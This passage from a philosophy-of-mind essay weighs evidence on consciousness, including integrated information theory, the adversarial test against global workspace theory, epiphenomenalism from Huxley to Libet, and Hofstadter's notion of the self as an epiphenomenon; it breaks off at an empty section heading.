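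Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues also tested a method that doesn't need the magnetic pulse. In a system at thermal equilibrium, such as a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature, small spontaneous fluctuations can be used to predict how the system would respond to a nudge. This prediction fails in a living brain, and the size of the mismatch measures how far the brain is from equilibrium. The researchers estimated the mismatch by fitting a mathematical model to ordinary EEG recordings. Its rank correlation with the PCI was 0.84 in the healthy volunteers and 0.68 in eight anaesthetised mice.

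Simulated pulses have distinguished levels of consciousness less well than real ones. In *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity* (2025), a variant of the index computed on models of individual brains averaged 130 for healthy people, 122 for minimally conscious patients and 116 for unresponsive ones. These differences are statistically reliable, but the groups overlap heavily, with standard deviations of 22 to 28.

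*Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which people with schizophrenia had a lower PCI than healthy people, even in a first episode. Nobody thinks they are less conscious. They may well experience the world differently, but a lower PCI evidently does not always mean less experience.

Even a perfect index of consciousness might not measure its cause, just as a falling barometer reliably precedes storms without causing them. The spread of varied signals might be what experience consists in. It might equally be something a conscious brain needs in order to be ready for experience, or a result, along with experience, of whatever wakes the brain up. The cases the researchers used to calibrate the index are also open to some doubt, because a person who reports nothing after an anaesthetic may have had an experience and forgotten it. The PCI results do refute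 the simple version of the complexity claim, since the same densely connected cortex can score 0.55 at one time and 0.23 at another. They fit the better version, that consciousness depends on how richly the parts are interacting at the moment, but they don't show that such interaction would produce experience in anything other than a brain.

### Integrated information theory

Tononi, who helped develop the PCI, has a theory that would settle the matter, called integrated information theory (IIT). He starts from features he takes to be self-evident in every experience, such as unity, and works out what a physical system must be like to have the same features. A unified experience requires a system that can't be divided into parts without losing something, and the theory measures this loss with a quantity called Φ (phi).

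Two pairs of switches give a simplified example of integration. In the first pair, each switch copies the other's last state once a second, so the pair's present state fixes its next state, which amounts to two bits of information. Cutting the wires between the switches and feeding them random signals instead destroys both bits, because the present state no longer constrains the next one. This pair is therefore integrated. In the second pair, each switch copies only itself. There are no wires between them to cut, so treating the switches separately loses no information, and the pair is not integrated. The full theory covers causes as well as effects, uses the cut that does the least damage, and counts only the most integrated system among any that overlap.

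A network without loops always has a Φ of zero. Tononi and Koch (2014) explain in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere* that its first units take their states from outside and its last units affect nothing within it. One can therefore divide the network by cutting only the connections from later units back to earlier ones, and no such connections exist. IIT can thus explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute little to consciousness, since its connections run mostly one way and its modules are independent. It can also explain why consciousness fades in deep sleep, when neurons fall silent regardless of their neighbours and so have little effect on one another.

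According to integrated information theory (IIT), an experience is identical with the cause-and-effect structure of an integrated system. On this view, consciousness is not something the network produces, so it is not a by-product. It also has effects, because it consists of the causal powers that the system's parts have over each other. Anyone who accepts this identity can keep the dependence claim and, if complexity is suitably defined, the complexity claim, while rejecting the by-product and no-effects claims.

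The success of the PCI does not confirm this. The index is a practical measure of how signals spread, and no one can calculate Φ for a human brain. A rival theory, that consciousness requires broad communication between specialised areas, would also predict a high PCI in waking people and a low one in deep sleep.

### A conscious grid

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson applied IIT to simple circuits that only perform a fixed mathematical operation on a string of bits, such as the operations engineers use to correct errors in stored data. If the gates are suitably connected, Φ grows without limit as the circuit gets larger. IIT therefore implies that such a circuit could be more conscious than any human, although it does nothing that anyone would call intelligent.

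Tononi accepted the conclusion and added that an even simpler arrangement would suffice: a flat grid of logic gates, each connected to its neighbours. Any cut that separates a large part of the grid from the rest must sever a long line of connections, so the integrated information grows as the grid gets wider. The gates need not even be active, because in IIT integrated information depends on how they would affect each other, not on whether they are currently doing so.

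To make the idea of a conscious grid easier to accept, Tononi invited Aaronson to stare at a blank wall. Nothing happens on the wall and there is hardly anything to think about, but it looks spread out, with every spot to the left or right of others and above or below them. Tononi thinks this experience of space has a lot of structure, and that grid-like maps at the back of the cortex are well suited to account for it. He also thinks people should trust a well-supported theory over their intuitions about grids.

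Intuition has misled people about brains before. Few would have guessed that a person could lack most of their neurons without this affecting whether they are conscious. But we learned this from patients who could speak for themselves, and nobody can check whether the grid is conscious. The maps in the visual cortex help a person see a wall, but they are part of a brain that does much else, so this is poor evidence that a map on its own would see anything. Aaronson replied that people know what "conscious" means only through clear examples, such as an awake human in contrast to a simple machine, and that a theory that reverses these examples is no longer about consciousness.

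That seems a good reason not to accept IIT on present evidence, though it does not prove the theory false. Replacing IIT's measure with a simpler one is unlikely to avoid the problem the grid raises, because an engineer can find a dull object that scores very high on almost any formula that rewards interconnection.

### The unfolding argument

A second objection to IIT concerns the importance it gives to loops. If a looped network runs for a limited number of steps, one can make a copy of the network for each step and arrange the copies in a row. A signal that would have returned to the same unit goes instead to that unit's counterpart in the next copy. This "unfolded" network has no loops, but it gives the same output as the original for any input.

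Adrien Doerig and colleagues turned this into an argument against IIT and similar theories in 2019. As *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes it, a system with a positive Φ always has a loop-free equivalent whose Φ is zero. Scientists learn about experience from what people say and do, and the two systems behave identically. If the original reports a toothache, so does the loop-free version. Scientists must therefore either accept such reports as evidence of experience in both systems and give up IIT, or reject them and be left with no obvious way to test the theory.

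*The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares two networks of noisy units that perform the same task equally well. In the looped network, each of four units switches on if an odd number of the other three are on, although it gets this right only 78 to 85 per cent of the time. The other network is a chain, in which the first unit is random and each later unit copies the one before it with about 70 per cent reliability. The first unit in the looped network matches its own state from two steps earlier with a probability of 0.577616, and the third unit in the chain matches the first unit's earlier state with exactly the same probability. The networks perform equally well from all 16 starting states, but the looped network has 0.28 bits of integrated information and the chain has none.

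Supporters of IIT knew about such cases. Tononi and Koch wrote that looped networks have loop-free equivalents and concluded that behaviour can never be a final test of consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three systems that count to eight in the same way and pass through matching sequences of internal states, but have different causal structures. According to the theory, they also differ in experience.

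One reply to the argument is that an unfolded human brain would be too large to have evolved. If each neuron counts as a unit that updates every millisecond, an unfolded brain that could run for one minute would need 60,000 copies of the original, or some five million billion units. So in animals, behaviour remains a fair guide to loops and perhaps to consciousness. Natural selection could also have favoured integrated brains because they do the same work with far fewer parts. However, the reply doesn't hold for every system. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) presents a loop-free equivalent no larger than the original.

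Another reply is that researchers can examine a system's internal mechanism, as well as its behaviour, to see whether it has loops. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) points out that unfolding preserves a system's external behaviour but not its internal mechanism. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) lists other practical and philosophical challenges to the argument's premises and treats the debate as unresolved.

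Examining their internal structure can tell the two networks apart, but it doesn't show that the loops make the difference to experience. Researchers might find that people stop reporting experience whenever certain loops stop working, which would support IIT. But interrupting a loop in a living brain also changes what the brain can do, so the evidence would fit equally well with a theory that experience depends on the function and that loops are merely how brains carry it out. Separating the two theories would require a person whose brain had been unfolded into an equivalent network without loops, and the two sides disagree about whether that person's reports would be evidence of experience.

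### IIT against the global workspace

Some predictions of IIT are easier to test, and in 2025 *Nature* published the results of a long-planned study that tested them against those of global neuronal workspace theory. That theory developed from Baars's idea that conscious information is information available across the whole brain. It holds that a stimulus becomes conscious when activity suddenly "ignites" and broadcasts it through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a leading part. Tononi and his colleagues instead expect the seat of consciousness to be mainly at the back of the cortex, where the connections are more grid-like.

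In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025), supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data. They showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They recorded brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging in 120 people, with magnetic sensors outside the head in 102, and with electrodes already inside the skull in 34 epilepsy patients.

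One question was where the brain holds information about what a person sees. A computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy using the electrodes at the back of the cortex. It managed about 70 per cent using those in the prefrontal cortex, which both theories allow. But it could tell which way a face was turned, which was also plainly visible, only from the electrodes at the back. This is awkward for a theory in which the prefrontal cortex helps to broadcast everything that a person experiences.

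The second prediction concerned the timing of brain activity. IIT predicts that activity at the back of the cortex lasts as long as the experience, and 25 of 657 electrodes there showed activity that tracked how long the picture stayed on the screen. IIT passed by the agreed criteria, although information about a face's direction faded after half a second even when the face remained in view. The workspace theory predicts a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appears and another when it disappears, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed this pattern.

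IIT did worst on the connections between areas. It requires sustained, high-frequency synchrony between the early visual areas and those that respond to faces or objects, but the researchers found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies. They had 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, which weakens the result, but the magnetic recordings were consistent with it. The workspace theory also failed on the measure that both sides had chosen, though a measure the researchers added later did detect the brief links with the prefrontal cortex that the theory predicts.

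Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They had tested where each theory places consciousness in the brain, but not the mathematics of Φ or the general idea of a workspace, so a supporter could change the location and keep the rest of the theory. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, published in October 2026, draws a lesson about measurement instead, since other theories share several of the failed predictions. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, have set out a similar contest in monkeys and mice, in which researchers can record from single neurons more freely than in people.

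The experiment has a more basic limit as a test of the complexity claim. Every participant saw every picture clearly, so the researchers never compared a brain that had an experience with one that had none. They could find that a supposed requirement for experience was missing, but not that any amount of interconnection is enough. Both theories also require a particular organisation, and neither supports the idea that dense interconnection alone is enough for consciousness.

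### Categories instead of wiring

Hofstadter also rejects the idea that dense interconnection is enough, but he explains consciousness at a higher level, by a brain's stock of categories. The wiring matters only because it makes those categories possible. This view avoids several difficulties. Nothing suggests that the cerebellum has a concept of a dog or a queue. During a seizure, so many neurons fire together that the brain cannot activate one idea without the others. A grid of logic gates, however wide, sorts nothing into categories, so Hofstadter can call it unconscious without having to explain away a high score for integrated information.

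The unfolding argument also has less force against Hofstadter. His strange loop is a loop among ideas, which need not correspond to a physical loop in the network's connections. If an unfolded network applied all the same concepts to the world and to itself, he would have good reason to call it conscious too, and he could accept its reports as true.

Sleep is harder to explain this way. A person in dreamless sleep still has all their concepts, so a rich stock of concepts cannot be enough for experience at a given moment. Some of the symbols must also be active, as Hofstadter's phrase about their "dance" implies. To test this, a researcher would have to recognise a symbol in a brain and tell when it was active. Ferrante and colleagues used a computer to distinguish faces from objects based on brain activity, but the patterns the computer used may not be the ones the brain uses. Nobody knows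 how to count a person's active concepts, either.

Tononi's example of a blank wall could help distinguish his account from Hofstadter's. If Tononi is right, someone who gazes at the wall with an empty mind has a richly structured experience while using almost no concepts. Hofstadter's account suggests that the experience should become less rich as symbols become less active. But a person has to think about the wall to report on the experience, which activates symbols such as "wall", "white" and "I". Infants, animals and machines may have far fewer categories, but they cannot settle the question by telling anyone what it is like.

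## Epiphenomenalism: experience as an effect that causes nothing

Epiphenomenalists hold that brain events cause experiences but that experiences cause no physical events, not even the tongue movements involved in saying "that hurts". Researchers who ask people whether they experienced anything usually assume, by contrast, that the experience helps to produce the answer. The word "epiphenomenon" probably comes from nineteenth-century medicine, where it meant a symptom that accompanied a disease without affecting its course. Hofstadter uses it instead for a large-scale outcome of many small events.

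### Huxley's frogs

The biologist T. H. Huxley gave the view its best-known statement in a Belfast lecture, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874). He starts from reflexes. A man whose spinal cord is cut through in the middle of the back can't feel his legs or move them at will, but they draw up when someone tickles the soles of his feet. Huxley concluded that the cord below the injury produces coordinated, useful movements without consciousness, and he used frogs to show how complex such movements can be.

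A frog with a severed spinal cord will wipe a drop of acid off its side with the nearest foot, even though the nerves in that patch of skin no longer connect to the brain. If someone holds that foot, the frog eventually uses the other one. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain can live for months. It sits still and would starve rather than feed itself, but it swims when thrown into water. If it is sitting on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs carefully across the edge onto the back of the hand. It appears blind, but if someone irritates its skin, it jumps forward and avoids a book in its way.

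Huxley's human example was F., a French sergeant with a bullet wound to the skull. Every few weeks F. spent 15 to 30 hours in a state in which he did not react to pins, electric shocks or noise, though he still dressed, smoked and walked about. Once, as he wrote to his general to ask for a medal, his doctor kept pulling away the top sheet of paper, and each time F. carried on writing on the next. At the end he read over a page that was blank except for his signature, and made corrections where the words on the missing sheets would have been.

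Huxley rejected Descartes's belief that animals feel nothing, because he thought it unlikely that anything as complex as consciousness would appear suddenly in human beings. He called animals conscious automata, and said their consciousness has no more influence on their bodies than a steam whistle has on a locomotive's machinery. He thought the same was true of people. On his view, the feeling of deciding to do something is only a "symbol" of the brain state that causes the action.

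His reasoning has five steps.

1. Damaged frogs, and perhaps the sergeant, do complicated and apparently purposeful things without consciousness.
2. Nervous machinery can therefore produce such behaviour by itself.
3. Healthy animals have the same machinery, and their feelings are effects of what it does.
4. The feelings of healthy animals therefore play no part in causing their behaviour.
5. The same reasoning applies to human beings, so their feelings do nothing either.

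Huxley admitted that nobody could prove the first premise, since nobody can show for certain that the frog or the sergeant felt nothing. The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), added that reasoning by continuity works in both directions. Someone could just as well start from the human brain, where intelligence comes with consciousness, and infer that a frog's spinal cord must have a dim consciousness of its own.

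The reasoning is weakest at the fourth step. Even if some actions can happen without consciousness, consciousness may still help cause others. The damaged frog would have starved beside its food, and the sergeant drank vinegar as readily as water. Huxley could put these failures down to the damaged brain tissue, and he might be right. But if the damage also removed experience, nobody can tell from such cases which of the two losses mattered. Huxley himself says only that there is "no proof" that consciousness moves matter, which is a weaker claim than that it doesn't.

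### The argument from causal closure

Epiphenomenalists now rely less on evidence from frogs than on causal closure, the principle that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. William Robinson, one of the view's few active defenders, sets out the argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). The argument assumes that pain is not a physical event. When someone with a toothache reaches for an aspirin, activity in the brain and nerves is enough to make the arm move. Pain could be a second sufficient cause, but the arm would have moved without it, so explaining the movement would never require mentioning pain. It is simpler to conclude that the pain causes nothing.

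The argument assumes that pain is nonphysical and does not support that assumption. Robinson says it gives people who are already dualists a reason to become epiphenomenalists, not a reason to adopt dualism. Some philosophers argue that even if the pain is brain activity, its mental properties would cause nothing.

Many people reject epiphenomenalism simply because it seems obvious that pain makes them pull their hands away from hot things. Frank Jackson replied to this objection in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experiences, such as the hurtfulness of pain. He gave the example of a Western in which the image of Lee Marvin's fist moves across the screen and the image of John Wayne's head jerks back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the projector and the film cause both. In the same way, one brain event might cause both a pain and the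 movement that follows it. Robinson points out that people who touch a hot stove often pull back before they feel any pain. So people can be mistaken about what caused a movement, though it does not follow that they usually are.

### James on pleasure and pain

As a medical student, James began an essay defending the view he later attacked. He stopped when he realised he had no proof of it, and he came to think the evidence was against it.

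James's best argument concerns the fit between how things feel and what they do to the body. Burns, hunger and suffocation are unpleasant, while eating when hungry and resting when tired are pleasant. If feelings influence behaviour, natural selection can explain this fit. An animal that enjoyed suffocating might put its head under water and, by James's estimate, die within four or five minutes. But if feelings do nothing, an animal could find burning delightful and breathing agonising and still be safe, as long as its brain made it avoid fire and keep breathing. Selection could not eliminate such an animal, because it would behave exactly like the others. Epiphenomenalists therefore seem to have to treat the fit as an enormous coincidence.

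There are exceptions, such as the pleasure of getting drunk. James thought these mostly involve things that are not vital or that few people encounter. He quoted the physiologist Fick, who remarked that if rivers ran with alcohol, people would by now either hate it from birth or be able to drink it safely.

Jackson answers the evolutionary objection with the example of a polar bear's coat. A thick coat helps the bear survive in the Arctic because it is warm. It is also heavy, which is a disadvantage, but the bear can't have the warmth without the weight. Evolution therefore produces useful traits and also their by-products. Jackson suggests that qualia are by-products of useful brain processes.

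This is a good answer to the claim that evolution could never produce anything useless, but it does not explain the fit that James described. Anyone who knows what fur is can see why a thicker coat weighs more, but nothing comparable explains why the brain process that makes an animal avoid fire should *hurt*. On the epiphenomenalist's view, a basic law of nature links that process to pain. If the law had linked it to delight instead, the bears would have evolved in the same way.

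Robinson answers James by distinguishing the brain events that produce a sensation, such as a sweet taste, from those in a reward system, which make an animal repeat or avoid whatever it has just done. Both kinds affect behaviour, so natural selection can match them up, favouring animals whose reward systems respond to nourishing food. Robinson then says that "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling the rewarding events cause. On this account, pleasure accompanies useful activities because the reward system responds to them.

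Robinson's first point explains why the two brain systems work together, but his second mostly changes the question. If rewarding events had caused a feeling just like agony, then by his rule people would call that feeling "pleasure", and James could still ask why eating in fact feels good. Robinson has not explained this, which seems a serious problem for his view.

Opponents of epiphenomenalism also have to explain why pain accompanies harm. Suppose that feelings do affect the brain, but that by some law of nature agony drew animals towards things instead of driving them away. Selection would then have produced animals that were in agony whenever they ate. So a dualist who gives feelings a causal role must also assume that agony repels by its very nature. That assumption is plausible, but an epiphenomenalist can't make it, because on that view agony never causes an animal to avoid anything.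 People who identify pain with the process that makes an animal avoid harm have the shortest explanation of the link between the two, although they still have to explain why that process hurts.

James also noticed that experience is most vivid when someone hesitates, as before a dangerous leap, and fades when an action becomes a habit. He took this as a sign that consciousness steers the brain when the outcome is open. This is weaker evidence than his point about pleasure and pain, because an epiphenomenalist can say that hesitation involves more of the brain activity that causes experience.

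### What people say about their experiences

Another objection concerns people's reports of their experiences. Yetter-Chappell (2022), who defends epiphenomenalism, presents this objection in *Dualism all the way down* before answering it. She imagines someone with a mosquito bite who says "Itchiness feels like this". According to epiphenomenalists, brain activity alone produces the words, so an exact physical duplicate who felt nothing is at least conceivable. The duplicate would say the same words as a result of the same processes, and would be wrong. Nobody would call the duplicate's belief justified, and if the person with the bite formed her belief in the same way, it is hard to see why hers is any better. The objection concludes that epiphenomenalism must be false, since she plainly does know that she itches.

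The objection is especially awkward for epiphenomenalists because they usually start from how experience seems to them. If epiphenomenalism is true, none of their experiences helped cause them to write their books.

Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), calls this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgment. He leaves it open whether experience has effects, but grants for the sake of argument that it has none. He then denies that beliefs produced by the same process must be equally justified. On his view, the person with the bite has the itch itself as evidence, which the duplicate lacks. Chalmers thinks there are independent reasons for treating knowledge of experience as special. A chair causes a belief about it only through light and the eyes, so the belief could always come from a hallucination. But people cannot be wrong in this way about whether they are having any experience at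 all. He concludes that they know their experiences through a more direct relation, which he calls acquaintance, though he allows that a distracted person can misjudge what an experience is like. *Chalmers on the Justification of Phenomenal Judgments* (2001) disputes that acquaintance can give the certainty he wants.

The philosopher Robert Kirk asks how anyone could be acquainted with something that has no effects. He supposes the brain also produces tiny electric currents that mirror its activity and influence nothing. People would never notice these currents or be able to think about them, and Kirk sees no reason why feelings without effects should be different. Yetter-Chappell replies that feelings are part of the person, whereas the currents are not. In her view, an itch can be part of the thought about it, much as someone can think about a song by humming it. She believes Kirk's objection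 works only if the person who has the feelings is purely physical, which a dualist need not accept.

This may well preserve the person's knowledge of her itch, but it does little to explain her speech. The neurons that move her mouth would have fired in the same way without the itch, so her knowledge of it has no influence on what she tells the doctor.

Robinson's answer deals with speech more directly. Suppose a brain event causes both a pain and a second brain event, which leads to the words "I am in terrible pain". The pain doesn't cause the words, but if the first brain event always brings pain with it, the words will not normally occur without the pain. Robinson thinks this link makes the report informative. He adds that his opponents are in much the same position, because even if the pain did cause the second event, no one could tell from the later events leading to speech whether the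 pain had been among their causes.

Jackson had made a similar point in 1982 with two newspapers. Someone who reads in *The Times* that Spurs won has good evidence that *The Telegraph* also reports the win. Neither paper gets its results from the other, but the match caused both reports. An observer could likewise reason from a person's cry back to a brain event, and from that event to the person's pain.

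Jackson later gave up both his defence of epiphenomenalism and the view that experience is nonphysical. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he says that readers can rely on the second newspaper only because they know how newspapers work, which they learned because newspaper reports affected them. A feeling without effects could not teach anyone how feelings relate to brain events. He also came to think that people know what it is like to see red because seeing red leaves a trace in memory, which an experience without effects could not do.

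The philosopher Michael Pauen argued in 2006 that even if people know what they are feeling now, they need to remember past feelings to have evidence of a law that links feelings to brain events. On the epiphenomenalist view, their brains would contain the same memories whether or not the feelings had occurred. Alexander Staudacher replied that nobody can prove they are not a brain in a vat either, yet people still know about tables and chairs. The comparison only partly helps epiphenomenalists, because someone who believes in tables also believes that tables helped cause the belief, while by the epiphenomenalist's own account no past pain helped cause anyone's memory of it. Philosophers still dispute Robinson's reply, and Strøm-Hansen (2021) sides with Robinson in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*.

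The argument from reports does not quite refute epiphenomenalism, since a reliable law between brain events and feelings would keep people's reports accurate. But epiphenomenalists have to assume that this law holds, and this makes their view much less attractive than it seems from the argument from closure.

### Libet's clock

The experiment most often cited in support of epiphenomenalism concerns the timing of decisions. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, asked people to make a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. Each person watched a spot of light that went round a clock face every 2.56 seconds, and afterwards reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before voluntary movements. It is too faint to see clearly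 in a single recording, so the researchers lined up the recordings from 40 movements by the moment the muscle became active, and averaged them.

When people said that they had not planned their movements, the readiness potential began roughly 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They placed the urge to move at roughly 200 milliseconds before the muscle did. Because the brain activity started about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge, many readers concluded that the brain had decided to move before the person did.

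Libet believed that a person who becomes aware of an urge to move still has time to veto the movement, so he thought his results left consciousness with a role.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed that the early part of the readiness potential may not reflect a decision at all. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and the person moves when it happens to cross a threshold. If *x* is the level of activity, it changes over a short time Δ*t* by

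(*I* − *kx*) × Δ*t* + random noise

The constant *I* is a weak push towards moving, which comes from the person having agreed to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which pulls the activity down more strongly the higher it gets. Without noise, the activity would settle at *I*/*k*, just below the threshold, and the person would never move, but noise eventually pushes it over the threshold.

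The slow build-up then results from averaging only the stretches of recording that ended in a movement, as Libet and his colleagues did. Someone who averaged a river's water level over the hours before each flood would likewise find a steady rise, although on most other days the river rose a little and then fell again.

*Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a second experiment in which Schurger's team tested the model. People sometimes pressed a button when they liked and sometimes in response to a sound that came without warning. If the model is right, people should respond fastest when their brain activity is already near the threshold. The fastest responses did follow a slow drift in voltage that had begun well before the sound, when nobody could have been preparing to respond to it.

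On this interpretation, the decision to move comes when the activity crosses the threshold. According to the review *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, this happens about 150 milliseconds before the movement. That is close to when people report feeling the urge, so the long gap between the brain's decision and the person's awareness of it largely disappears.

Later work has refined and complicated the model. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, used noise that changes more slowly, as real brain activity does, and derived predictions about how the shape of the readiness potential relates to how long people wait and when they think they decided. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip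 a tedious wait with people who skipped on instruction. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as the action approached, especially when people chose for themselves. Random drift alone does not predict this, so some more consistent preparation seems to take place as well. *Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, found that the early readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move, and its introduction describes the signal's role in starting an action as still contested.

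Even on the original interpretation, Libet's experiment provides little evidence about whether experience has effects. It concerns only the urge to move, in a task where participants had no particular reason to move at one moment rather than another. They had already heard and understood the instructions and agreed to take part, and the experiment did not test whether those experiences influenced what they did. Nor did it test decisions that may take weeks of conscious thought, such as whether to accept a job.

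An event can also come late and still have effects. The reported urge came about a fifth of a second before the movement, and an event at that point could contribute to the movement or stop it.

The order of the urge and the readiness potential could not have refuted epiphenomenalism. If the urge had come *before* the readiness potential, epiphenomenalists would have said that some still earlier brain event caused both. Their view is about what causes what, and the order of events cannot settle that. The same limit applies to later studies, such as those in which John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues predicted simple choices from brain activity several seconds in advance, though far from perfectly.

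In other experiments, by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, people judged that they had partly controlled movements they had not controlled. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people sometimes give reasons for a judgement that had nothing to do with how they reached it. These findings weaken arguments that rely on what seems obvious about the causes of behaviour. But such errors don't show that experience never causes behaviour, just as misremembering where we left our keys doesn't show that memory never helps us find them.

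### By-products that have effects

The weight of a polar bear's coat, like the sound of a heart, is a by-product that has effects. As Jackson says, it "slows the animal down", so it affects every hunt. He needed the example only to show that evolution allows useless or even harmful by-products, and the example doesn't support the further claim that experience causes nothing. Huxley's whistle doesn't support that claim either, because steam that escapes through the whistle can no longer drive the wheels.

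Much of the evidence people offer for epiphenomenalism supports, at best, the claim that evolution did not select for experience. The frog that wipes off acid and the hand that leaves the stove before the pain begins suggest that nervous systems can do useful things without experience, so evolution might have favoured those abilities without favouring experience. But to show that experience has no effects, one would need evidence that people would behave the same way if their experience were different but their brains were the same.

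The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober use mice to illustrate why it is hard to test whether experience causes anything. Mice with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails. Cutting off the parents' tails tests whether the tails are the cause, because it leaves the parents' genes unchanged. The offspring's tails turn out just as long, so the genes are responsible. The equivalent test for pain would be to remove the pain without changing the brain event that accompanies it. No one knows how to do this, because an anaesthetic removes pain by changing the brain. If pain is identical with a brain event, the test is impossible even in principle, and if a law of nature links the two, an experimenter would have to suspend the law. The case that experience has no effects therefore depends on the argument from causal closure and on whether experience is nonphysical.

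## What Hofstadter means by calling the self an epiphenomenon and an illusion

Hofstadter also calls the self an epiphenomenon, but he does not mean that it has no effects, which was Huxley's view of feelings. He explains the word with a story in chapter 7 of *I Am a Strange Loop*. He reached into a small cardboard box to lift out about a hundred envelopes and, as he squeezed the stack, felt a marble in the middle. He looked between the envelopes and found nothing, but when he squeezed the stack again, he felt it again. He took the envelopes out, tried to shake the marble loose, and checked that each envelope was empty.

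Hofstadter eventually worked out the cause. An envelope has three layers of paper and a layer of glue at the tip of its V-shaped flap, so that spot is harder to compress than the rest. With a hundred envelopes lined up, the hard spots together felt just like a ball. He had been so sure of the marble that he could have estimated its width (about half an inch) and its hardness, although nothing in the box was round. He nicknamed the box "Epi", kept it for three decades, and sometimes takes it to lectures so that people can feel the marble for themselves.

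He defines an epiphenomenon as a "collective and unitary-seeming outcome" of many small events, which people may not notice or even suspect. The marble is collective because no single envelope feels like a marble, and unitary-seeming because it feels like one object rather than a hundred bits of paper. In the next sentence, however, Hofstadter calls an epiphenomenon a large-scale *illusion* produced by small events that are real, which is a different idea. A traffic jam is the collective outcome of what many drivers do, but the drivers stuck in it are not under an illusion.

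In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter had used the word "epiphenomenon" for something equally real, the threshold of about 35 users at which a computer system slowed down sharply. He jokingly told its programmers to find the place where the number 35 was stored and change it to 60. There was no such place, just as a sprinter who runs 100 yards in 9.3 seconds does not have "9.3" stored anywhere in his body.

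Hofstadter doesn't explain the slowdown, but Denning (1968) had already described a likely cause in *Thrashing*. Programs on a shared computer compete for its fast memory, and the system moves blocks of data called pages in and out as programs need them. When too many programs are running, each one displaces pages that another is about to use, so the machine spends its time moving pages while its processor waits. The slowdown is real and can lead people to go home.

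### The two senses compared

| | Philosophers' sense | Hofstadter's sense |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to the small events | They cause it, and it is something further | It consists of them |
| Physical effects | None | Whatever the small events do together |
| Usual mistake about it | Thinking that it causes behaviour | Thinking that it is one solid object |
| Example | Pain, if epiphenomenalism is true | The marble in the envelopes |

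The hard spots in the envelopes resisted Hofstadter's fingers and prompted him to search, and his belief that there was a marble kept him looking. The marble itself had no effects because it did not exist. So if a self is like the marble, the brain activity that gives rise to it can have effects, and so can a person's belief in it. Calling the self an epiphenomenon in this sense therefore doesn't support the no-effects claim. The envelope example doesn't show whether a thought does anything that its neurons would not have done anyway.

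### What the illusion is about

The nonexistent glass marble corresponds to the idea that each person has a single, indivisible "I", which stays the same from birth to death and is the ultimate source of what the person does. Hofstadter thinks nothing in the brain matches this description. But in chapter 8 he says that selves are strange loops and that, fortunately, some strange loops are not illusions, because otherwise people would be illusions too. Yet in chapter 20 he calls the "I" a myth and an illusion. The two chapters are compatible if the loop is real and the illusion is that it is something solid and indivisible.

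Hofstadter also uses a comparison from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who likens the "I" to a banknote. The paper has almost no value in itself, and people accept it only because others do, yet whole economies depend on it. The comparison is good, but it weakens the case for the word "illusion", because people who expect a twenty-dollar bill to buy lunch are right, and they would be mistaken only if they thought the paper itself was precious.

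Landsman makes a similar complaint in his review for *Physics Today*. He compares the self to temperature, another collective effect, which no single molecule has. He says one could use Hofstadter's reasoning to call the whole world of classical physics a mirage created by quantum physics, and he finds it hard to see what anyone gains by regarding such things as illusory.

In Chapter 20, a dialogue between a sceptic and a character who speaks for the book, the sceptic asks why Hofstadter favours the description in terms of particles, when physicists describe a gas sometimes by its temperature and sometimes by its molecules and consider neither description an illusion. The other character gives an answer of sorts, saying that the everyday view of the self includes magical thinking, such as belief in immaterial souls that appear from nowhere and later vanish.

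A story in chapter 21, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows what difference this makes. A machine scans Hofstadter's body, destroys it, and sends the information to Mars and Venus, where other machines build exact copies. Each copy is convinced that he is Douglas Hofstadter. If a person has an indivisible "I", it must have gone to Mars, gone to Venus, or perished, and nobody could find out which. Hofstadter says that no such "I" exists and that both copies are right to call themselves him. Some people will find this hard to accept, but rejecting the indivisible self does remove a seemingly unanswerable question.

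Landsman is still right about the word "illusion". Physicists stopped believing that heat is a fluid without concluding that heat is an illusion. People can likewise stop believing in an indivisible self without denying that selves exist.

### "Hallucination", "by-product" and "inevitable"

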